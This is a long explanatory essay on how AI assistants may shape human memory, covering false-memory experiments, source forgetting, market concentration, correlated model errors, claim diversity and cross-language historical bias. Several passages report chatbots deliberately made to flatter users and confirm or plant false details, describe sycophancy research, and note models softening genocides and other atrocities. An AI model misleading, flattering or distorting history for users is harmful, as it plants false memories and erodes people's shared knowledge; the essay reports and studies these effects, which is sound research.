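Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed in the 1970s that misleading questions can change what witnesses remember. Someone who sees a car at a stop sign and then answers a question that mentions a yield sign may later report the yield sign. *The misinformation effect* (2026) replicated this work without AI and again found a robust effect. Part of the effect came from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which may also happen when a chatbot asks the questions.

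Loftus and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the earliest experiment on false memories with a chatbot built on a language model. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*). One group went straight to the memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One of those five asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

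Some participants answered these questions in a written survey, some answered a scripted chatbot, and the rest talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. If someone confirmed that there was a camera, it praised them for their attention and added that the footage might show the robbers' vehicle. Everyone took the same memory test that day and again a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details that participants in each group reported as true.

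| What came before the test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On average, users falsely remembered 1.82 of the five planted details, or 36.4%, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe that figure as a share of users.

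The fixed-script chatbot did not do detectably more harm than the survey, so a chat window by itself seems to make little difference. The agreeable chatbot, which confirmed people's mistakes and built on them, did more harm than the survey. Its users were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the group that went straight to the test.

Over the week, false memories held steady in the agreeable chatbot's group and increased in the group that was asked no misleading questions. The chatbot group's rate therefore fell from more than three times the baseline to 1.8 times, and the gap narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16. Some of the false memories that the chatbot seemed to cause on the first day would have formed anyway, through the passage of time or the first test itself. The remaining gap is large for a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes.

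This was a police interview, in which the chatbot asked the questions. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation more like ordinary use. Its 180 participants, in five groups of 36, read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. A control group then did nothing further. Two groups read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and two discussed the article with it. The model was honest with one group of each pair, and for the other the researchers had it mix false points in with the true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had been in the article, five of them about the false points.

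People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and recognized the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both can be true, because a meaningful effect could easily go undetected in a group of 36 people. Participants took the memory test in the same session, so it is unknown whether these false memories lasted even a day.

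The difference between talking and reading matters for the wider argument because asking one question and getting one answer is more like reading the summary, for which the evidence is weaker. In a discussion, the model has several chances to introduce an error, and the person has to think about what it said in order to reply.

The researchers planted the errors in both experiments. The results therefore show that people can take false details from a chatbot into memory, but not how often that happens when someone asks an ordinary question of an assistant whose makers have tried to make it accurate. Estimating that would require both the share of answers that contain errors and the share of those errors that people take in. If, for illustration, one answer in 20 contained a false detail and people took in a quarter of those details, about one answer in 80 would leave a false memory. The rate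 would also differ by topic. Participants in Chan's experiment couldn't look anything up, and those in the second had read only one article, whereas people outside the laboratory usually have other sources.

Adopting a chatbot's errors can make people's memories less alike. In Chan's control group, nearly everyone was right about the planted details, so any two people would have agreed on about 81% of them, assuming each detail and each person is independent. In the group with the agreeable chatbot, about a third of people held each error, so two people would have agreed on only 54%. Nearly nine in ten would have had to hold each error before that group agreed as much as the control group.

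The result is different when people start out divided. Suppose a population is evenly split over which of three people invented a device, so that two people picked at random agree 33% of the time. If the same 36.4% of people adopt the assistant's answer and the rest stay evenly split, agreement rises to 42%. A shared error is therefore more likely to make beliefs converge on questions where people disagreed or had only a vague idea, and people probably ask an assistant many such questions.

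### Forgetting where it came from

People can correct a false detail more easily if they remember where they got it. According to the standard theory, memories aren't labeled with their source, so people infer it from how a memory feels, for example from whether they recall a voice, a page or the effort of working something out. The participants who remembered seeing a toaster that their partner had only mentioned had inferred the wrong source.

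In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember what came from an AI. Each of 184 participants produced five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, with a chatbot's help on half of the problems. The participants then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with or without the chatbot. A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and said which they had worked on, and whether the idea and the wording had each come from them or from the AI.

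Participants were worst at remembering where an idea came from when they had shared the work with the chatbot. Compared with ideas that were entirely their own, their odds of naming the right source were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when they had the idea and the AI wrote it up. Odds are not probabilities. If, hypothetically, people named the right source for 90% of the ideas that were entirely their own (odds of nine to one), they would do so for roughly 31% of the AI ideas they had written up and 56% of their own ideas that the AI had written up. When the AI had done both steps, participants did better than these separate effects would suggest, though still not as well as with their own work. They also overestimated their accuracy.

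Putting an AI's idea into one's own words therefore makes it easy to forget that the idea came from the AI. The effort of writing leaves the same traces in memory as the effort of coming up with the idea. People also rephrase an AI's ideas when they explain its answer to a friend. But the participants were inventing solutions, so the finding may not apply to facts about history.

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements, each on one of six websites. Three of the sites, such as ChatGPT, carried AI-written material, and the other three had human authors. In a surprise test afterwards, participants were good at recognizing the statements. The researchers used a statistical model to separate memory for the source from guessing. When participants had forgotten the exact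 site, they had an estimated 12% chance of remembering that a statement came from a site with human authors, and an estimated zero chance of remembering that it came from an AI site.

People were nearly as bad at remembering a human source, so the study gives no strong reason to think that AI is uniquely forgettable as a source. Nobody had told them that the source would matter, and they may never have looked at it. Still, the study suggests that people can recognize a fact soon after reading it without knowing that a machine supplied it.

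Forgetting that a belief came from an assistant matters when the assistant turns out to have been wrong. Suppose an assistant gives users the wrong date for a local flood, and months later its maker announces that its answers about the flood were unreliable. A user who remembers getting the date from the assistant can now doubt it, but one who believes she learned it at school has no reason to, even if she hears the announcement. She also can't properly judge how much other people's agreement should count. If her brother gives the same wrong date, and neither remembers that they both asked the same assistant, each will take the other's answer as confirmation.

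A correction that names the false claim and replaces it doesn't require the listener to remember where she got the claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared correcting claims with discrediting their source in experiments with 1,223 people, using a one-sided article about economics written by ChatGPT. Participants who first read an explanation of why AI can mislead trusted AI less in general, but the article still influenced their reasoning about as much. ChatGPT's own short warning that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect. Correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, but only the correction and the explanation together removed it.

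The researchers told these people the source several times, and they answered the questions within minutes. If a warning about the source does little even then, it is unlikely to do more months later, when people have forgotten the source. Correcting the false claims looks more promising, but somebody first has to know which claims were wrong and then reach the people who believe them.

### The experiment nobody has done

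These studies follow people one at a time or compare the averages of groups. None tests whether people who use the same assistant separately end up with overlapping memories, including the same mistakes. An ordinary memory experiment could test this with fairly small changes.

Researchers would first ask two popular assistants several hundred factual questions, many times each, and keep about 24 subjects on which at least one assistant repeatedly makes the same mistake or omission. They would not plant errors or alter the assistants. The list should include some subjects that most people know something about and some that hardly anyone does, because the results will probably differ between the two.

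The researchers would then recruit perhaps 300 people who don't know each other and test what they already believe about each subject. They would randomly assign each person one source for each subject: the first assistant, the second assistant, a web search without AI summaries, or an encyclopedia article that is the same for everyone. Participants would ask in their own words, for an everyday purpose such as preparing to talk about the subject over dinner, and would not know that a memory test was coming. The researchers would save every answer shown on screen.

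Because sources would be assigned at random, any two people would share a source on some subjects and not on others. Each pair could then be compared with itself across subjects, so it would not matter that two engineers of the same age already resemble each other. The encyclopedia article would show how much similarity any shared source creates, so that an effect books also have isn't attributed to assistants in particular. Comparing people who used different assistants would show whether switching products protects against the first one's errors.

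Memory should be tested after a week and again after three months. Because being tested on a topic strengthens memory of it, each topic should appear in only one of the two tests. People would first write what they remember without help, then answer specific questions with "don't know" as an option, and then say where they think they learned the information. Finally, they would answer the questions again with the assistant open, to show who had learned the answers and who had learned only where to find them.

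For each pair of people and each topic, the researchers would record whether both gave the same correct detail, the same wrong detail, different wrong details or nothing. The main result would be how much more often two people gave the same wrong detail when they had used the same assistant than when they had used different sources. If the rates were 9% and 2% of topics, the shared assistant would account for the difference of seven percentage points. If the difference was small, the assistant's saved answers would show whether it had told people different things or they had forgotten what it told them.

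Three hundred people make 44,850 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each person belongs to 299 of them. A standard test that treated them as independent would give significant results almost everywhere. The researchers could instead reshuffle the random assignment of sources thousands of times and count how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one they observed. They would also need all 24 subjects, because 300 people who hear the same mistake about one flood reveal little about mistakes in general.

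After the three-month test, half the participants could receive a notice that the assistant had made errors on some topics, while the other half could receive a list of the false claims with the right answers. A final test some weeks later would show which of the two changed what people remembered, and whether people who had forgotten where they got a claim were harder to correct. Everyone would get the right answers at the end.

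## How many people use the same few assistants, and how alike are the answers?

About one person in seven uses ChatGPT in a given week, assuming that each user OpenAI counts is a different person. OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Someone who opened Gemini once in a month counts the same as someone who used it every day.

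### How concentrated the market is

Two research firms have estimated how use is divided among AI assistants. Sensor Tower counts users worldwide. *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market* (Pearl, 2026) reports its main result, and *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (InternetUA, 2026) gives fuller figures. Comscore counts prompts in the United States, and *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) reports its figures.

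| | Monthly users worldwide | Share of users, end of May 2026 | Share of US prompts, January 2026 | Share of US prompts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.1 billion | 46.4% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% | 2% | 11% |

Both firms' figures are rough. Sensor Tower's 662 million for Gemini is well below the 950 million that Alphabet reported in July. Comscore relies on people who agreed to let it track them, and Rijo notes that Comscore gave no margins of error for these shares. But the two sets of shares are close, and in both, three companies have more than four fifths of the market.

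The market became less concentrated in the first half of 2026. By Comscore's figures, the chance that two randomly chosen American prompts went to the same assistant fell from about 52% in January (0.70² + 0.17² + 0.02²) to about 35% in June. Many people also use more than one assistant. Sensor Tower's shares imply about 2.4 billion users in total, but this counts people once for each assistant they use.

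How much this matters depends on whether different companies' assistants give the same answers. Suppose each assistant always gives everyone the same answer to a given question, and any two assistants agree on 80% of questions. The chance that two people asking the same question would get the same answer would then have fallen from 90% in January to 87% in June. If the assistants agreed on only 20% of questions, it would have fallen from 62% to 48%.

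These shares exclude the AI answers that people see in web search. Google places summaries called AI Overviews above its results, and Comscore found them on 39.4% of desktop Google searches in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025. According to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, Google says that more than 2.5 billion people use these summaries each month, more than use any assistant. Many of them never chose to consult an AI. Someone who uses Google to check an answer from Gemini may get a second answer from the same company's models.

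People who use the same product don't always use the same model. Since October 9, 2026, all free Gemini accounts have been limited to one model, Flash-Lite, while paying customers can choose stronger ones. A free user and a paying user may therefore get different answers to the same question.

### How many people look up facts

A count of users includes people who only want help with a letter or code. OpenAI and Harvard researchers analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and classed 24% of use as search and 51.6% as "asking", a broader category that includes requests for advice. Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, relays these figures and puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. At 24%, that would be roughly 600 million searches a day, or about 4% of the 13.7 billion that Ahrefs gives for Google.

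The share has probably grown since then, though it is hard to say by how much. DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, a news brief written by an AI model, gives a much higher figure. According to the brief, OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only questions that led ChatGPT to search the web. That would be more searches per day than the total number of messages ChatGPT received per day in July 2025, so the figure needs a better source.

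Surveys have followed news most closely of all the factual uses of AI. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026* and found that 10% used an AI chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Among people under 35, the figure was 16%, according to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. Press Gazette reports no increase in Britain or the United States.

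Far more people use generative AI for any purpose than use it for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) cites an earlier survey in six markets, where weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The two surveys cover different countries and years, but they suggest that most users don't regularly get news from an assistant, though they may still ask it about history, health or the law.

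None of these surveys measures how many people rely on an assistant for facts, meaning they usually ask it first and accept what it tells them. The closest evidence comes from the Reuters Institute's survey. The Decoder reports that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get this way, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The rest often read only the assistant's summary of the subject.

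### Asking again, and asking another company

Tan and colleagues found that when one model answers the same request repeatedly, its answers differ more in wording than in content. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, had a similar result and also compared models from different companies. According to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, the researchers put real users' requests to a large number of models. In nearly four out of five cases, one model's answers to a request were barely distinguishable.

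The researchers also asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all of the 1,250 answers were variations on two metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. When asked to describe an iPhone case, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising".

Across all the requests, answers from these two models had an average similarity of 81%, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 82%. These scores measure how close whole answers are in meaning, not the share of words or claims that match. They would be easier to interpret alongside scores for answers from people, because if 1,250 people wrote a metaphor about time, many of them would probably choose a river too.

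The study suggests that switching to another company's assistant may bring less variety than people expect. Its main limitation for memory is that it used open-ended and often creative requests, and a creative answer such as a metaphor can't be wrong. Similar answers to factual questions do no harm if they are correct. Whether people come to share errors depends on how often the models are wrong in the same way.

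### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two models may fail on the same questions, and when both fail, they may give the same wrong answer. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the results of more than 350 models on public tests and on a task that involved screening job applicants. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

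Suppose two assistants each get ten questions out of a hundred wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both fail on about one question in a hundred, and give the same wrong answer to about one in three hundred. Now suppose half of each assistant's mistakes are on questions the other also gets wrong, and their wrong answers to those questions match 60% of the time. They will then give the same wrong answer to three questions in a hundred, nine times as many. Both assistants are as accurate as before, but someone who checks one against the other will catch fewer errors.

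Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same design. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shashwat Goel and colleagues likewise found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. As models improve, users may therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be the same across assistants.

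Some of this similarity may come from the tests. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to make one wrong option tempting, and a class of students would often fall for the same one. The official answer is also sometimes wrong, and then every model that gives the true answer is counted as making the same error, which affects the best models most. Questions typed into an assistant come without a list of options, which leaves more room for two models to be wrong in different ways. The models in both studies are also at least a year and a half old, so the 60% figure may not hold for current assistants.

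### Why the models resemble each other

Jiang and colleagues suggest three possible causes but stress that nobody has yet established which of them matter.

Companies may train their models on much of the same text, since every company that collects text from the public internet will pick up the same encyclopedia articles and widely copied mistakes. If hundreds of websites give the wrong date for a battle and two give the right one, models from several companies could easily learn the wrong date.

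Companies also adjust their models in similar ways after the initial training. Typically, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the company trains its model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If the judges at different companies prefer similar answers, the models will drift toward the same style and the same safe choices. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Murthy, Ullman and Hu subtitled "Alignment reduces language models' conceptual diversity", where "alignment" means this later training.

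Finally, companies may train new models on text that older models wrote. Some generate this text on purpose, and others collect it by accident because so much online text now comes from AI. A model trained on another's answers can pick up its phrases and errors, even if different companies built the two models.

Researchers could partly separate these causes by comparing models before and after the later adjustments. Similarity that is already there before the adjustments would suggest shared text is responsible, while an increase afterward would suggest the adjustments are. Synthetic data should leave more specific traces, such as a false detail that appears in the answers of both older and newer models but not in earlier human writing.

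### Counting the claims in 1.7 million answers

People rarely ask a question in exactly the same words, and different wording could bring out different facts. In the largest study of this, Wright and colleagues measured what they call epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world that a source offers. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

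The researchers chose 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall, and used the same 200 requests for each, such as "write me an essay about" followed by the topic. Every model answered each request twice, once from its training alone and once with passages from the top 20 Google results for the topic. This produced 1.7 million answers.

Another language model then split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, or roughly 40 per answer. To count the distinct claims, the researchers grouped those with the same meaning, putting two together only if each followed from the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" belong in one group. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" belongs in another, because the month doesn't follow from the first two claims.

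Comparing every claim with every other would have taken far too long, so the software compared each claim with the six most similar ones. Sampled groups averaged 4.17 out of 5 for quality, but about 14% of the ungrouped claims checked should have been in a group.

The simplest measure of diversity would be the number of groups. That would treat a claim that appears in every answer in the same way as one that appears once in 10,000. The researchers therefore used a formula that ecologists apply to species in a habitat:

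diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims that belong to a particular group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. Suppose that three models each make 100 claims about who invented the radio, and that the claims name four people:

| | Marconi | Popov | Tesla | Hertz | Diversity |
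|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 4.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Model C | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

All three models name four inventors, but nearly everyone who asks Model C will hear only about Marconi. For Model B, the sum is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.94, so its score is exp(0.94), or about 2.6. A model with a score of 4 is twice as diverse as one with a score of 2, but a sum twice as large does not mean twice the diversity.

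The researchers also had to correct for how long rare claims take to turn up. A repetitive model may have almost no new claims left after the first thousand, while a more varied model is still producing them, so stopping both at a thousand would underestimate the variety of the second. The researchers therefore estimated how completely each sample covered what the model would produce, mainly from the number of claims that appeared only once. If 100 claims out of 1,000 appeared only once, coverage is about 90%, meaning the next claim has about a 90% chance of belonging to a group already found. The researchers then cut down the larger samples until all the models had the same coverage.

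### More diverse than before, less diverse than search

Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against the idea that models can only become more uniform as companies train them on each other's output. Synthetic data could still be reducing diversity, with other improvements outweighing the loss.

Retrieval also raised the models' average score, from about 940 when they answered from their training alone to about 1,600 when they could use the search results. The benefit was larger for some countries' topics than for others. It also depends on what is on the web, and Wright and colleagues warn that it could disappear if AI-written pages come to dominate the search results.

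Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Small models scored about 220 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models repeat the same claims because they memorize more of their training text. Small models may also score higher because they make more things up. The score counts false claims the same as true ones, so a model that invents a different date for a battle in each answer would look more diverse than one that always gives the right date. The researchers acknowledge that diversity has to be considered together with accuracy, but they did not check whether the claims were true.

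For comparison, the researchers took up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic and processed them in the same way. Search had an average score of 3,110, higher than any model's. GPT-5 came closest with 2,621, which makes search 18.7% more diverse (3,110 ÷ 2,621 = 1.187). The University of Copenhagen's press text, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly says GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less diverse than Google. It was 15.7% less diverse.

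The gap was much larger for most models. Search scored about twice as high as the average model with retrieval and more than three times as high as the average model without it. These figures are minimums, because the web pages covered a smaller share of what search offers than the models' answers covered of what the models can produce. More pages would have raised the score for search.

But few people read 40 web pages about a topic. The score for search describes what a population could learn if its members spread out over all those pages. If 200 people search for the Berlin Wall and all open only the first result, they will read the same claims. If the same 200 people each give GPT-5 a different request, they will get 200 different essays that overlap a good deal but not completely. In that case, the assistant's users would learn more varied things than the search users.

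Which of these is closer to reality depends on how people search. To find out, researchers would need to record which pages a few hundred searchers open and which answers a few hundred assistant users receive, then compare people within each group. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, Google users wrote more varied advice than assistant users did, which suggests that searchers do read different pages to some extent. But as AI summaries appear above more of Google's results, more searchers will also start from text written by a model.

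The study also left out Gemini and Claude, which together received about 41% of American prompts in June 2026. And each score describes a single model, so two models could both score 2,000 whether they make the same claims about a topic or entirely different ones. The researchers could find out which by pooling the claims from both models and recalculating the score, which would hardly change if the second model added almost nothing.

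### Answers that depend on who is asking

The comparisons so far do not account for personalization. Assistants increasingly adapt to each user, which could make the answers two people get more different.

They do this partly by saving notes about earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes from ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to research. Of the 80 participants, 65 had at least one note. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without being asked. About half the notes contained something psychological, such as a goal, a belief or a fear of failure in major career decisions.

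Notes like these will probably affect advice more than facts. Two people who ask whether they should study medicine may get quite different answers if one of them has a note about a fear of failure, but they should still get the same date for the fall of the Berlin Wall. For questions about history, the notes may mainly affect which facts the assistant includes. If the question is about early radio, it could tell an engineer about Marconi's transmitters and a musician about early concert broadcasts.

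Dash and colleagues studied the notes ChatGPT saved but did not test how those notes changed its answers. Tan and colleagues tested the effect on answers, but only for one user at a time. To measure the effect on a population, researchers would have to ask the same questions several times from each of many people's accounts. If answers from two accounts differed no more than repeated answers from one account, the notes would not protect against convergence.

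Follow-up questions can also make the answers people get less alike. The Nation Thailand reports that in the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use AI for news named the chance to ask follow-up questions as a key benefit. Two people may begin with the same answer about an election and then ask about different candidates. Participants in the nutrition study by Mittal and colleagues similarly asked ChatGPT about their own height and weight.

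Assistants also tend to agree with the views users express, which researchers call sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this in all five assistants they tested in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They traced it partly to training on people's preferences, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. This kind of training may make models resemble each other, but it could also make them give different answers to users with different views.

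Flattery of this kind can preserve people's existing errors without giving everyone the same one. The agreeable chatbot in the robbery experiment confirmed whatever a witness had already got wrong. If ten witnesses had started with ten different mistakes, it would have strengthened all ten. The effect depends on users revealing what they think, so it should be weaker for a plain question like "Who invented the radio?" than for "Popov invented the radio, didn't he?"

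Suppose 60% of a town believes the mayor closed the hospital to save money and 40% believes there was another reason. Two residents picked at random agree 52% of the time. If an assistant tells everyone that the reason was money, and half of the minority accepts this, agreement rises to 68%. If the assistant instead agrees with each person, agreement stays at 52%, but both sides become surer of their view. The Decoder's summary of the *Digital News Report* mentions a similar worry, that personalized answers could reinforce what people already believe and splinter public debate. People on the same side could also pick up the same supporting details from the assistant, which would make memories more alike within each side while the two sides stayed as far apart as before.

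## Whose version of the past do the assistants give?

Nobody alive today remembers the French Revolution, but it is still part of how French people think about their country. Parents, teachers, monuments and films pass on knowledge of it to each generation. This shared knowledge is collective memory in the historical sense, and people now also get it from AI assistants.

### Schoolbooks, broadcasters and the internet

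Scholars of nationalism have long argued that shared media helped create nations. Guey and colleagues draw on Benedict Anderson, who held that print let strangers who would never meet think of themselves as one people. Schoolbooks taught children who their nation's heroes were, and governments added holidays and statues. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a campaign to establish Popov as the inventor of radio. Broadcasting could later reach a whole country on the same evening. Until 1955, the BBC was Britain's only television broadcaster.

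It is hard to say how much the internet did to break up these national audiences, though many people think it was the cause. In Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025), Taha Yasseri cites Barbara Misztal, who saw modern societies as having many specialized memories instead of one common story. She attributed this to the growing variety of social life, so the internet may only have added to an existing trend. The internet also gave people a common source in Wikipedia.

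Yasseri expects assistants to make collective memory more uniform, because they favour the most common accounts and users may mistake repetition for consensus. Wikipedia's readers can find an article on the September 11 attacks and another on the conspiracy theories about them, and they can see how editors settled on the wording. An assistant usually gives one answer, and its maker may not disclose the text it was trained on. Yasseri is making a prediction, and he doesn't measure whether people's knowledge of history has become more uniform.

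A schoolbook is usually used in only one country, while people all over the world use the same assistant. The assistant could therefore spread one account of the past more widely than any national broadcaster, or give each country a different account in its own language. Viewers of a national broadcast know that millions of others are watching, but someone who asks an assistant about the French Revolution does so alone and doesn't know who else got the same answer. As a result, people could learn the same facts from assistants but be less aware that they share them.

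### English accounts of other countries

Wright and colleagues, who counted the distinct claims in models' answers, also tested whose knowledge those answers contained. Their topics ranged from the Dreyfus affair in France to Brazilian Carnival. For eight countries, they compared the models' English answers, written without search results, to the English and local-language Wikipedia articles on the same topics.

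The models represented claims from the English articles better than claims from the local-language articles for five of the eight countries. For the other three, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The models represented topics from the United States better than those from any other country. If only the Portuguese article on a Brazilian coup describes how people in the countryside reacted, someone who asks a model about the coup in English will probably not learn about that reaction.

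Part of the gap may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They chose only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which favours English. A longer article also contains more claims that an answer can match, so English would have an advantage wherever its article was longer. All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show what Brazilians learn about Brazil when they ask in Portuguese.

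Search results added more variety to the models' answers about topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than to those about topics from the other seven countries in the study. Wright and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they ran every search from the United States. Google adapts its results to the user's location, so a search for an event in Ethiopia may return mostly American and other English-language pages. If those pages repeat each other, they add little variety to a model's answer.

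The data fit this explanation, since the models gained more from search results that were more varied (the correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match). But the same pattern would appear if the web had fewer pages about some countries. France and Russia also did well in a search from the United States, so location cannot fully explain the differences. Running the Ethiopian searches again from Addis Ababa, in both Amharic and English, would help separate the two causes.

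### The same question in another language

When people ask in their own language, they often get an answer closer to their country's version of events. Guey and colleagues found this for Popov and also for Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg. Bi Sheng appeared in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% of answers in other languages. The Brazilian aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared in 81% of answers in Portuguese and 66% of answers in other languages. The Wright brothers and Newton appeared in nearly every answer in every language.

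If each answer is independent, the figures for Popov imply that two people who ask in Russian will get matching answers about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), meaning that both answers include him or both leave him out. For two people who ask in other languages, or for a mixed pair, the figure is about 50%. Russian speakers would therefore match each other on this point more often than they match anyone else, as they might after using the same schoolbook.

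The models presented one inventor as the only candidate in just 4.6% of all answers, but in 23.6% of answers about insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is much better known than his Romanian rival Nicolae Paulescu. Models named a single inventor in 11.2% of answers to open questions, but in only 3.1% when the question named two rivals. People who have never heard of Paulescu are therefore the least likely to learn about him, because they don't know to mention him in their question.

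Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) tested more sensitive subjects than inventions in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*. They gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian, and asked for a yes or no answer to each. Answers in all four languages agreed almost completely that Ion Antonescu's wartime government was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. They differed much more on whether Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War, had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the overall consensus, answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 on that statement.

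Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When the researchers asked a model the same question four times, they got the same answer every time in only 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the language. The models also had to answer yes or no, so their answers lack the qualifications an assistant would normally include.

Language has a similar effect on answers about territorial disputes. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took inconsistent positions in Chinese and English. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), on China's claims in the South China Sea, all eleven models' average scores moved in the same direction when the question was in Chinese. This shift occurred whether the model came from a company in China, the United States or Europe.

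A model doesn't always favour the country where its developer is based. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that a Korean model strongly supported Korea's claim to Dokdo, a group of islets that Japan also claims. But neither the Chinese nor the Japanese model favoured its own country's claim to the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu Islands. On the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery, the Korean, Chinese and American models all leaned toward Korea's position.

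Language is also a poor guide to whose account a text contains, because a government can publish a great deal in a language that few of its citizens speak. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of articles from state media, compares Russian and Ukrainian coverage of Crimea. In English, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the facts on most of the topics. They wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. State media are only a small part of English writing about Crimea, however, and the study did not test what models learn from them.

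### Softened and invented history

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* that the most common problem was that models softened events or left out the worst of them. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and wrote two short accounts of each, one following mainstream scholarship and one following a distortion that a government or political movement had promoted. They asked five models about every event in eleven formats, such as a plain question, a textbook passage and a museum label. Three other models judged which account each answer was closer to.

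With neutral requests, between 10.6% and 31.6% of answers, depending on the model, were no closer to the factual account than to the distorted one. At most 4.2% of these failures, or little more than 1% of all answers, fully endorsed the distorted account. Softening was far more common, as in the researchers' illustration of an answer that calls a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Such an answer contains no obvious falsehood. It may even make the killings harder to recall for readers who already know about them, if the forgetting that follows selective conversations also follows selective answers from an assistant.

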